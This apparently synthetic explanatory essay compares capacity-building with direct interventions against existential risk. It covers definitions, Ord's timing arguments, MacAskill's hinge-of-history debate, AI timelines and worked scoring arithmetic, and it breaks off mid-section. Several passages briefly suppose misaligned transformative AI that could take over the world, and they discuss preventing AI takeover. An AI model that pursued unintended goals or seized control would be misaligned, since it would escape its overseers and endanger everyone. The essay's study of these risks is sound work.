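# Capacity-building and direct interventions against existential risk: why they receive different priority scores

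## The two kinds of objective and how they are sorted and scored

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered virus that kills everyone and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Governments, charitable foundations and research institutes fund work to reduce these risks. They have more ideas than money or trained staff, so they have to rank their objectives.

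The objectives are of two broad kinds, direct interventions and capacity-building. A direct intervention aims to lower by itself the probability or harm of a specific danger. Examples are deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth and checking orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a lethal virus. Capacity-building increases the people, knowledge, money, institutions or political support available for later action against risk. Examples are training specialists in biosecurity (protection against dangerous organisms) and founding a government office for catastrophic risks. Field-building is capacity-building that enlarges or improves a community of researchers and practitioners.

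A priority score is a number or rank for how much an objective deserves the next unit of money, labour or attention. Policy teams, funders and specialists answering surveys assign these scores. Some of the surveys are Delphi studies, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Capacity-building and direct interventions often receive different scores, though not always in the same order. One possible explanation is expert bias, a systematic error that comes from the experts' interests, their selection or the scoring method rather than the merits of the objective. The scores may also depend on the strategic stage of the effort against a risk, meaning how near the danger seems, how well people understand it and how many already work on it. For AI, the stage depends largely on timelines, the estimates of when AI with transformative effects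 will arrive. Testing either explanation requires a definition of capacity-building, and writers on the subject have defined it in several ways.

### What makes a risk existential

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes a risk by its scope (from one person to all future generations), its severity (from barely noticeable to crushing) and its probability. An existential risk has crushing severity and affects all, or almost all, future generations. Such a catastrophe could happen in four ways. Humanity might go extinct. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair. Or it might reach maturity without such flaws and ruin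 its prospects afterwards.

Global catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk. It is the risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the shorter term "catastrophic risk", gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order as examples, and treats existential risk as a subset.

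The choice between the two notions changes what a score measures. Counting only biological humans on Earth, Bostrom puts the number of possible future lives at 10^16 or more. At that figure, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Anyone who accepts this calculation will care about changes in existential risk of hundredths of a percentage point. A scorer who counts only people now alive, or who gives equal weight to disasters from which humanity would recover, could rank the same objectives differently.

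### Schemes for telling the two apart

Part of the difficulty is the word "capacity". ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, found no broadly accepted definition of it. Organisational development, institutional economics and political economy each treat it differently, and the people in ECDPM's case studies worked from their own implicit ideas. Writers on existential risk have tended instead to define capacity-building by contrasting it with direct interventions.

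In the policy implications of the 2013 article, Bostrom says that people can mitigate some small existential risks today, either directly, as with asteroids, or indirectly, by building up resilience and reserves that would help humanity survive a range of extreme events. Bostrom thinks it more important to build capacity for the larger risks that will arise later in the century. This capacity consists of collective wisdom, foresight about technology, and the ability to mobilise a strong, globally coordinated response when necessary. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so one is very unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. Bostrom therefore gives priority to the later risks, because most of the biggest ones seem to come from technologies still to be developed.

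In Bostrom's scheme, capacity belongs to humanity as a whole, and it is not obvious that a course for forty policy analysts counts as a small part of it. The scheme groups resilience and reserves with mitigation, although many people would call them capacity.

In the same year, Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University, distinguished broad from targeted ways of influencing the distant future in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Many later writers took up the distinction. Approaches range from very broad, such as improving education for talented young people, to very targeted, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in between. Broad approaches rely on unforeseeable ripple effects. For example, a child cured of blindness becomes a more productive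 adult, the parents gain time for other things, and each change affects further people. Targeted approaches aim at more specific effects, or at a narrow class of ripple effects. Beckstead did not claim to know where on the spectrum the best opportunities lie, and called the question a major gap in knowledge that nobody seemed to be investigating seriously.

Two months later, Beckstead's (2013) talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* introduced the word "capacity", contrasting work on "specific pivotal challenges" with work to enhance humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of possible challenges. Broad intervention and capacity-building only overlap, although this contrast makes them look identical. A programme that trains specialists in engineered pandemics builds capacity but is still quite targeted, because its graduates will be of little use against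 an asteroid. The difference matters when someone uses an argument for or against broad interventions to rank a training programme.

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, later split Beckstead's distinction in two. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, distinguishes the number of causal steps between an action and its intended effect from the number of causal paths to that effect. Handing out bed nets against malaria has few of either, because a family only has to hang up the net for it to keep mosquitoes off. Promoting peace has many of both, since peace could lower existential risk in countless ways, each through a long sequence of events. Some writers therefore call an action direct or indirect depending on the number of steps, and narrow or broad depending on the number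 of paths. Cotton-Barratt (2015) used the terms this way in a forum comment and was particularly suspicious of actions that are both indirect and narrow, because a mistake about any one step could prevent the whole effect.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a plan needs five steps to succeed, one after another, and each has an 80% chance. The plan works about 33% of the time. With three such chains of steps, independent of each other, the chance that at least one works rises to about 70%. Real chains are rarely independent, since a single change of government can break several of them, and the number of steps depends a good deal on who is counting. Having many chains also helps only if they lead to good outcomes. Better forecasting, for instance, can help reckless developers of a technology as well as careful ones.

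Under this scheme, capacity-building is usually indirect but not always broad. A direct intervention can have many steps. For example, a treaty against biological weapons targets a specific danger, but it has to go through negotiation, ratification, inspection and enforcement before it stops anyone.

Five members of Effective Altruism Norway arranged the objectives of policy for future generations in a pyramid, where each level supports those above it. The bottom level is research into what a good society would look like and how to bring one about. The middle level is reforming policy-making institutions so that they are able to plan far ahead (through forecasting and scenario planning, for example), motivated to do so, and free from obstacles such as short election cycles. The top level is action that influences the future directly, including preventing catastrophes. For example, if a government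 can agree on indicators of a society's long-term health, it can set up forecasts of them. Voters can then see the distant effects of a policy, which gives politicians a reason to spend money on preventing disasters.

The pyramid explains why someone might fund capacity first, but doesn't show that they must. One reader objected that the middle level seems optional, because ordinary lobbying and coalition-building can win a particular measure without changing the political system. Besides better early warning against accidental nuclear war, the top level includes an all-hazards process for national risk assessment and the appointment of a national risk officer. Despite the level's label, these last two are capacity-building by the definition above, because they build institutions for later use.

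Public policy scholars had identified the same category much earlier. Lorraine McDonnell and Richard Elmore wrote RAND's *Alternative policy instruments* in 1987, after a period of education reform in the United States, to classify the mechanisms that turn policy goals into concrete actions. They distinguished mandates, which order people to do something; inducements, which pay them to do it; capacity-building, which invests in their ability to do it later; and system-changing, which moves authority to somebody else. Schneider and Ingram's *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* also treats capacity-building as a separate category, alongside authority, incentives, symbolic and hortatory tools, and learning. In their account, policy gets people to do things they would not otherwise have done or enables them to do things they might not have done.

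Some lists of policy instruments have no separate category for capacity-building. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, an overview of how governments choose instruments, tabulates several such inventories. Hood's consists of nodality (roughly, a government's position at the centre of information), authority, treasure and organisation. Linder and Peters's ranges from direct provision and subsidy to regulation and exhortation. A grant for training specialists would fall under "treasure" in Hood's list and "subsidy" in Linder and Peters's.

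For McDonnell and Elmore, capacity-building is one way of pursuing a goal that a mandate might also serve. A government worried about engineered viruses could order laboratories to screen their customers, or it could train inspectors, and it could compare the two by their effect on that one danger. Bostrom and Beckstead instead compare actions against a single danger with actions against a whole range of them. A scorer will therefore consider one risk when treating capacity as a means, but all of them when treating it as an end in itself. This difference alone can turn nearly equal scores into widely different ones, as the arithmetic further on shows.

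Recent AI policy still lists capacity-building separately. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of India's framework, lists six pillars, including capacity-building, risk mitigation and institutions. The capacity pillar covers courses for citizens and officials, training for police in detecting crimes committed with AI, and support for 500 doctoral students and 13,000 undergraduates and postgraduates. The AI Safety Institute is placed under institutions and a national system for reporting AI incidents under risk mitigation, although both would also provide people and knowledge for later use. Because the capacity pillar leaves these out, and much of the capacity it builds is for adopting AI, its score would be a poor guide to the value of training people to prevent catastrophes.

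### Cases that fit badly

Pandemic exercises are a good test of any of these schemes. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, recommended international scenario plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics. It also recommended building international attention and support for reducing existential risk in general. The second recommendation is capacity-building on almost any view. An exercise looks direct because it addresses a named danger, but it does not itself stop a virus. It produces officials who have practised together and a plan with fewer gaps.

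The same difficulty turns up in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from the most capable AI systems. It draws on lessons from public health, citing Polaris II, a multinational simulation that the World Health Organization ran in April 2026 to test information flows, staff mobilisation and cross-border coordination. One of its 130 detailed indicators covers exercises with AI scenarios and comes under monitoring, early warning and response. Another covers multinational exercises with AI scenarios and comes under coordinated governance and capacity-building. Both indicators draw on the same regional exercise reports, so one drill could satisfy both. The scoring rules allow a single fact to support different indicators, though not to count twice within one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*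 does not add up the results into a total for each country, which could have counted the same drill twice.

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are harder still to place. Such a test checks, before release, whether a model could for example help an unskilled person make a weapon. If a developer holds the model back because of the result, the test has acted on the danger. If the model passes, the testers still have their methods, datasets and experience, and the next test will be better. The documents scatter this work accordingly:

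- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts research on evaluations under a heading for building the capacity of future governance, safety and security. The same heading covers tighter security at AI projects, to keep systems away from terrorists and rogue states, which is about as direct as AI policy gets.
- Press Information Bureau has access to evaluation datasets under infrastructure and the development of testing methods under institutions.
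- World Internet Conference has a heading for model safety evaluation, but moves evaluation tools to capacity-building once the aim is to share them with countries that lack them.

Sources also differ on where general disaster preparedness belongs. A store of food, fuel and medicine would help after a volcanic eruption as well as after a war. Bostrom counts such reserves as indirect mitigation, while the Norwegian pyramid puts them at the top, among the direct actions. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposed set of indicators for a society's resilience to AI risks, classes emergency management and response services as "coping capacity", distinct from vulnerability and from the longer-term capacity to adapt. It notes that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap. Its examples of "transformative" capacity, which it does not yet treat as a separate category, include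 using AI to patch the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which most people would regard as a clear example of a direct intervention.

How these cases are sorted can create or hide a gap between the two groups' average scores. Suppose the direct and capacity groups each contain two objectives, with hypothetical scores of 5 and 6, and a pandemic exercise with a score of 8 could go in either group. Both groups average 5.5 without the exercise. Adding it to one group raises that group's average to 6.3, and a reader who sees only the averages may conclude that experts prefer that kind of work.

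A workable rule for sorting objectives is to ask how much of their value would remain if the named danger vanished. Screening software written for one family of viruses would lose nearly all its value, while a crisis team that had practised together would keep most of it. Because the answer is a matter of degree, a scorer would do better to list borderline objectives separately than to force them into either group.

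### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders and researchers score objectives on three criteria. Importance is how much is at stake, tractability is how far extra effort would help, and neglectedness is how little is being done already. In their strict form the three are factors whose units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

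The last factor is neglectedness. An extra million dollars increases spending by 10% in a field that spends ten million, but by only 0.1% in a field that spends a billion. In practice, scorers often give each criterion a mark out of five or ten and add or average the marks. This is quicker, but the result no longer has a unit, and a very low mark on one criterion lowers an objective's score much less than it would if the factors were multiplied.

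Each factor is hard to score for capacity-building. Importance depends on which dangers the new capacity would help with. Tractability has to cover both building the capacity and then using it. *Development as Capability Building Foundation for Problem Driven Change* (2026), on the reform of government agencies, distinguishes capacity, which is potential, from capability, which is the ability of empowered officials to turn that potential into performance. A new law is capacity, but it changes nobody's behaviour until officials can interpret and enforce it. If a training programme has a 50% chance of producing good specialists, and those specialists have a 50% chance of being in a position to act when needed, the chance of success is 25%.

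Neglectedness depends on how the scorer defines the field. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones. The EA Forum reports this as an argument for narrow work, even among people who differ somewhat over the merits of each. The figure makes sense if "broad" means education, science and peace, but it doesn't apply to training people who work on existential risk, which is capacity-building in a field that is itself small. Scorers will call such training crowded if they file it under education, but neglected if they file it under biosecurity.

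### An illustration in figures

In this hypothetical example, a direct objective and a capacity objective cost the same. The direct objective would cut a 2% existential risk by a tenth, or 0.2 percentage points. It has a 30% chance of success, so its expected risk reduction is 0.06 points. The capacity objective would cut total existential risk, assumed to be 10%, by a fiftieth, which is also 0.2 points. It has a 25% chance of success, so its expected risk reduction is 0.05 points.

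The direct objective leads narrowly, with an expected risk reduction of 0.06 percentage points against 0.05. The capacity objective addresses five times as much risk (10% against 2%), but the direct objective is expected to remove six times as large a share of the risk it addresses (3% against 0.5%). If the scorer credits the capacity objective only with its effect on the 2% risk, perhaps because the form has one row for each danger, its expected reduction falls to a quarter of a fiftieth of 2%, or 0.01 points. The direct objective is then worth six times as much, although neither programme has changed.

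| What the scorer credits to the capacity objective | Direct (points) | Capacity (points) | Direct ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its effect on the total risk of 10% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Its effect on the 2% risk alone | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Its effect on the total risk, plus the help it gives to the direct objective | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the new specialists, if the training succeeds, would raise the direct objective's chance of success from 30% to 50%, on top of the effect already counted. The extra 20 percentage points apply to a cut of 0.2 points and arise in a quarter of cases, so they add 0.01 points and make the two objectives equal. The bonus exists only if somebody also funds the direct objective, so the value of one objective depends on whether the other goes ahead. A list that scores each objective alone cannot show this.

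Crediting capacity with the whole 10% assumes that the programme helps as much against an asteroid as against a virus. If it helps with only half of the total risk, its worth falls to 0.025 points. The 10% total is also a guess. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put existential risk for the century at 10 to 20%, and stressed how much such estimates rest on subjective judgment. All else equal, the capacity objective matches the direct objective's 0.06 points if the total is 12%, and is worth 0.10 points if it is 20%. Even at 10%, capacity scores higher for the same money if its programme costs half as much as the direct one, because the money that buys 0.06 points from the direct objective would then buy 0.10 from capacity.

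Assuming 10^16 future lives, even the narrow gap of 0.01 points in the first row amounts to a trillion lives in expectation, so a scorer who shares Bostrom's view has reason to take it seriously. The gap is also much smaller than the likely error in any of the inputs. A published ranking omits both facts, since it lists the direct objective first and the capacity objective second whether the ratio is 1.2 or 6. Readers can tell a near tie from a wide lead only if the scorer also publishes the estimates and the list of dangers counted.

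## Arguments from timing and uncertainty

The worked example gave each objective a cost and a chance of success but no date, and the date can matter as much as either. An hour of research on a danger thirty years away may do less good now than in twenty years, when researchers will know more, while an hour of recruiting may do more good now because the recruits will have longer to work. Ord argued on these grounds in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people should build capacity first and leave most research on specific dangers until later.

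### Ord's case for building capacity first

Ord begins with a reason for delay. Suppose someone believes that AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. Some of that work will have been wasted if it turns out that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that work on regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord criticises the decision to rely so heavily on luck, though not the failure to foresee the outcome, because the same work done later would have been guided by a better idea of what mattered most. Ord calls the underlying problem nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Other things being equal, a unit of labour is therefore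 worth more the later it is done.

Four effects favour earlier work instead. One is course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is going in the right direction and changing it if not. Ord's example is a community that builds up specialists in one risk when it should be building up people who can work on several. If it notices the mistake early, it trains fewer people for the wrong job.

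Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in a person's or organisation's abilities that needs little upkeep. A degree is worth more early in a career than late, because there are more years to use it. Ord counts political influence as self-improvement, and gives particular weight to making a movement less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year after inflation will buy about twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour faster, because recruits bring in others. Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. A movement's growth levels off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart.

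Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth. If averting a risk takes a long series of discoveries, hiring many researchers in the final year cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this effect, because the examples in the business literature seemed to involve lead times of a couple of years at most. Serial depth is also the only one of the four effects that directly supports early research on a specific danger, while the other three mainly support capacity-building.

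General resources such as money, supporters and political influence suffer much less from nearsightedness than specialised research does, because their owners can redirect them. Suppose there are five possible lines of research, only one of which will turn out to matter, and nobody can yet tell which. An hour spent on any one of them has a 20% chance of being useful. An hour of fundraising avoids this risk if the money can be saved until the right line is clear. Capacity-building has this advantage only when the resources it produces are flexible. A course that teaches a technique for controlling one design of AI is nearly as likely to be wasted as research on that design, since engineers may build something else.

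Ord roughly estimated the size of these effects. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on choosing a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He did not say exactly what baseline he used for the tenfold figure. If it is the same baseline in both cases, these estimates would imply that an hour of movement-building in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research. Ord did not base either factor on data or a model, and he asked for quantitative work on the question.

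Ord's advice also depended on how far away the danger was. In a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, it was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, so there was plenty of time for growth, and early research could easily be misdirected. He recommended more meta-level work (course setting, self-improvement and growth) for the next decade, with more of the effort going to object-level work (research on specific risks) in the decades after that. Career advice might shift similarly, from movement-building or course setting to accumulating flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work.

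On this view, a high score for capacity-building is justified only for a limited time. A funder who followed Ord in 2014 should have expected to lower the score later, although whether scorers did so is a separate empirical question.

### Why some research cannot wait

Readers raised several objections under the EA Forum copy of the essay, which came from the Global Priorities Project. One commenter argued that a movement needs real work to gather around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord had already made part of this point. He thought that early research can help with fundraising and give a subject the academic standing it needs to attract mainstream researchers, and that it would be extremely difficult to keep a movement going if its work remained too abstract for a long time.

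The same commenter argued that concrete research teaches things that planning cannot, just as programmers learn by building a rough version of their software and revising it. Ord had allowed an exception here too, since specialists may have to do some research early to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. But he insisted that such research is justified by its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. The commenter conceded that the essay already covered some of the objections, but still thought that the direct value of research counted, because somebody eventually has to do the work and published results remain available to everyone.

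A funder following Ord's reasoning would favor the early projects that teach the field most or draw the most people into it, even if they barely reduce the risk. The commenter would also fund a dull project that solved a small part of the problem. The commenter added that talent matters too, so an outstanding AI researcher should probably do AI research whatever the decade.

A third objection was that movements disband and people lose interest before they use the capacity they have built. Ord's essay treats the danger of collapse as a reason to strengthen organisations early and to be careful about rapid growth, but it does not discount the expected gains to account for that danger. This discount matters more for some kinds of capacity than for others. A movement with a hypothetical 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. An hour of recruiting that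 would yield a hundred hours if the movement survived then yields 36 in expectation, which is still excellent. A fund that would double over the same period, but disappear if the movement collapsed, yields only 72 cents per dollar in expectation.

Ord later added another reason for early research, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when a risk will materialise, each extra unit of work on it tends to achieve less than the one before, and the amount of work done each year will probably rise. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so one more researcher makes a larger difference. Early research therefore hedges against having less time than expected, and Ord accepted that the effect could be large. This trade-off is the subject of much of the mathematical work on dividing effort between research and growth.

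A commenter on the Global Priorities Project copy had made a similar argument. The reply was that early researchers take the easy problems and leave harder ones for later researchers, so the gains cancel out. That may be right if the danger comes late, but if it comes in ten years, only the early work will have been done.

### Planning when nobody knows the date

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave his own forecast for transformative AI, by which he means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its developers did not intend). His median date of 2038 is close to the earlier survey's 2040, although the survey asked about a somewhat different milestone. But 2038 was only 12 years away when Ord wrote, while 2040 was 26 years away when the first essay appeared in 2014.

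Ord's argument depends more on the spread of his forecast than on its median. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, leaving a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI arrives before about 2029 and the same chance that it arrives after about 2126. He defends this wide range by pointing out that well-informed people disagree and that many of them are very uncertain themselves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect transformative AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

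Ord warns that policymakers may respond to this uncertainty by choosing whichever date suits them, as long as some expert finds it credible, or by waiting for the uncertainty to go away, which probably will not happen until the events are upon them. He recommends hedging instead. Because the world will be least prepared if transformative AI comes soon, plans should give that case somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He thinks professionals already working on AI risk hedge strongly and may even have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date, though he is unsure about this.

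The case for slow projects rests on the chance that transformative AI arrives later. Ord's examples include founding a research field or an organisation, writing a book, completing a PhD, and training promising students in AI safety or AI governance. Most of these would be worse than quicker options if only the next three years mattered. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have had without that risk.

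The same reasoning applies to other delays. The table compares a project that pays off after a delay with one that pays off at once, on the assumption that the delayed project is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it pays off.

| Years until the project pays off | Chance that AI arrives first, on Ord's forecast | Expected value that remains | Advantage needed to match the quick project |
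|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 10 times |

An advantage of 1.25 times is small compared with the uncertainty in priority scores. But AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and Ord points out that this raises the value of direct work done today, sometimes by more than the risk of arriving too late lowers the value of slow work. If neglect made direct work 1.5 times as valuable, the five-year project would need an advantage of about 1.9 times instead of 1.25. Ord guesses that an option that seems best but takes five to ten years to pay off is still the best about half the time once these considerations are included.

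Ord draws on experience for his evidence that slow projects can succeed. He and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, around 2016, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that advanced AI was too close, but he has since met many people who credit the book with bringing them into work on the largest risks. Ord took part in two of these three successes. They show that slow projects can succeed, but not how many similar fields, organisations and books failed.

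Nearsightedness is also a problem in the longer scenarios. Ord writes that by 2035 other companies may lead in AI, other politicians will hold office, and the core technology may have changed as much as it did in the nine years before 2026. He therefore recommends less enthusiasm for approaches that depend on the details of today's world. A proposal based on one company's current products could be excellent if transformative AI arrives in 2028 but useless if it arrives in 2035, while a competent team of analysts could adapt.

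*Broad Timelines* leaves open whether a unit of effort does more good if AI comes soon or if it comes late. A rough research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three cases. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A longer wait gives people more time to gather money, researchers and knowledge. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to the note. At that pace, its resources would be roughly two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Outreach to high-school and college students looks much less valuable in the 2027 case, since few could do much in time.

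There are also reasons to concentrate on the early case. One is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if automation comes in two to ten years. People who can do direct work immediately should lean towards the short end of that range and funders towards the long end, because large sums are hard to spend well before new staff and organisations exist. Two people who agree about the dates and the stakes might therefore give the same training programme different scores because one has skills to offer and the other has money. The note adds that direct work aimed at an early date also builds some capacity, because it creates a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

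### Saving capacity for the most influential time

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill considered a much longer delay than Ord's. He asked whether altruists should spend their resources now or pass them on to people who could use them better, perhaps centuries later. He defined the influentialness of a time as the expected good that someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly. It depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. If people today have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources correctly and some future person would have an 80% chance, the future person should get it, other things being equal.

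In this argument, investment includes both money and efforts to increase the number of impartial altruists. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, describes saving and movement-building as "buck-passing" strategies, which let better-placed people act when the important moment comes. On this view, capacity-building is better than direct work even if nobody can yet name the danger it will address, but people should save that capacity for the most influential period.

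The conclusion depends on the present not being that period, and MacAskill gives two main arguments that it isn't. One concerns base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise that chance to 1 in 10, we would need evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the person is in that group than if they are not. For a well-run medical trial with a conventionally significant result, that ratio is around 3, and the arguments that this century is decisive are informal.

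The other argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 knew too little science to do much about the distant future, and would have done better to pass resources on to the present. Knowledge is still improving, so people today may be in the same position relative to their successors.

Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that the base-rate argument starts from the wrong assumption. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once, so the chance that a given century is decisive should fall as the centuries go by. Under Laplace's rule for events with an unknown but constant chance, an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord preferred to measure history in human lives instead of years. He estimated that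 about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a slightly different starting assumption.

MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on when the count begins, and that the probabilities of being the most influential person do not add up to one across everyone who will ever live. He also noted that Ord's figures concern the chance that a decisive event happens, while his own question was whether people alive today are the ones who can do most about it. A century could be decisive and still be a poor time to spend money if nobody in it knew what to do.

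Even in 2019, MacAskill did not tell altruists to save everything. He put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, and thought that even the lower figure might justify large spending on whatever would be best if it were true. Saving for later also works only if the fund survives. If there is a 5% chance each year that the fund fails or its managers abandon its purpose, a dollar left for 200 years has an expected value of about 60 cents, even though it would grow 17,000-fold if neither happened. Ord also forecasts a 90% chance that transformative AI will arrive within the first hundred of those years.

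About five years after the article, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed MacAskill. The interview included a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

### What people can leave to later AI

By then MacAskill was writing about a much nearer critical period. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments and companies would then face many decisions in quick succession, some very hard to reverse. They would also have abundant expert labour from AI, which raises a new objection to capacity-building, that training people for years may be pointless if AI will soon do their jobs better and more cheaply.

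A sceptic can extend the objection to nearly every problem and conclude that only alignment is worth preparing for. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is misaligned, it will take over and preparations for other problems will not matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve those problems. In the version that Forethought published, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. For example, extra money for the manual search for new drugs has limited value if AI soon makes the search dramatically faster. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, because it will probably arrive late in the technological explosion.

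But many problems must be addressed before a superintelligent adviser exists. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and might then own the more capable systems built later. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and a treaty made now may still apply when armies of drones exist. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it.

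Other problems take time to solve however good the advice is. Negotiators may need years to agree on a treaty. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office well before. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count human training among these delays. If humans remain in control, they will still make very important decisions, and their knowledge and beliefs may not change fast enough once events speed up.

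For training programmes, the trainee's future role therefore matters more than the subject of the course. The case for training is strongest for people who will make or directly inform decisions, such as ministers, civil servants and treaty negotiators, because an AI system cannot do their learning for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments begin training staff to use AI advice now, and note that American and British officials in sensitive areas cannot easily use the most powerful models available to the public. The case is weaker for researchers who mainly produce analysis that AI could soon supply. Their training is useful mostly in the years before that happens, so a six-month course is more likely to be worthwhile than a six-year degree. Even for problems that can mostly wait, MacAskill and Moorhouse want at least a few people to develop expertise, in case the technologies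 involved affect other challenges.

In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for deferring most philanthropic spending until the intelligence explosion, after investments in AI have grown by perhaps 10 to 100 times. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), Carol N reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested spending about 5% of a large donor's current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30 to 50%.

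Part of the reply is that other donors own AI shares too. In Carol N's example, a billion dollars given now might be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If every donor's investments grow tenfold, the same donor will later have ten billion dollars, but the field will receive a trillion a year, so the donor's share will be only 1%. The other part is that new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and more money later cannot make up for those years.

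Carol N quotes MacAskill, who agrees that the best spending now often enables donors to give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. She replies that ordinary grants already do much of this, because they seed organisations and give donors practice. The gap between 5% and 30 to 50% therefore depends partly on how much capacity a grant for direct work also builds.

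## Models of how to divide effort

Carol N and MacAskill disagree about a share of a budget, which a list of priority scores cannot settle because an objective ranked second might deserve 40% of the money or none of it. To work out the share, a funder has to estimate how quickly additional spending on each kind of work becomes less useful, and how likely the danger is to arrive before slower work produces results.

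Some economic models address only how much to spend in total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, calculates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the lowest expert estimates of that risk. This is an argument for spending much more, but it doesn't help anyone choose between funding a laboratory and funding a training course.

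### Paying for research before acting

In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) asked how much money should go to reducing global catastrophic risk directly and how much to research into which measures work best. Such research is a form of capacity-building because it adds knowledge for later use.

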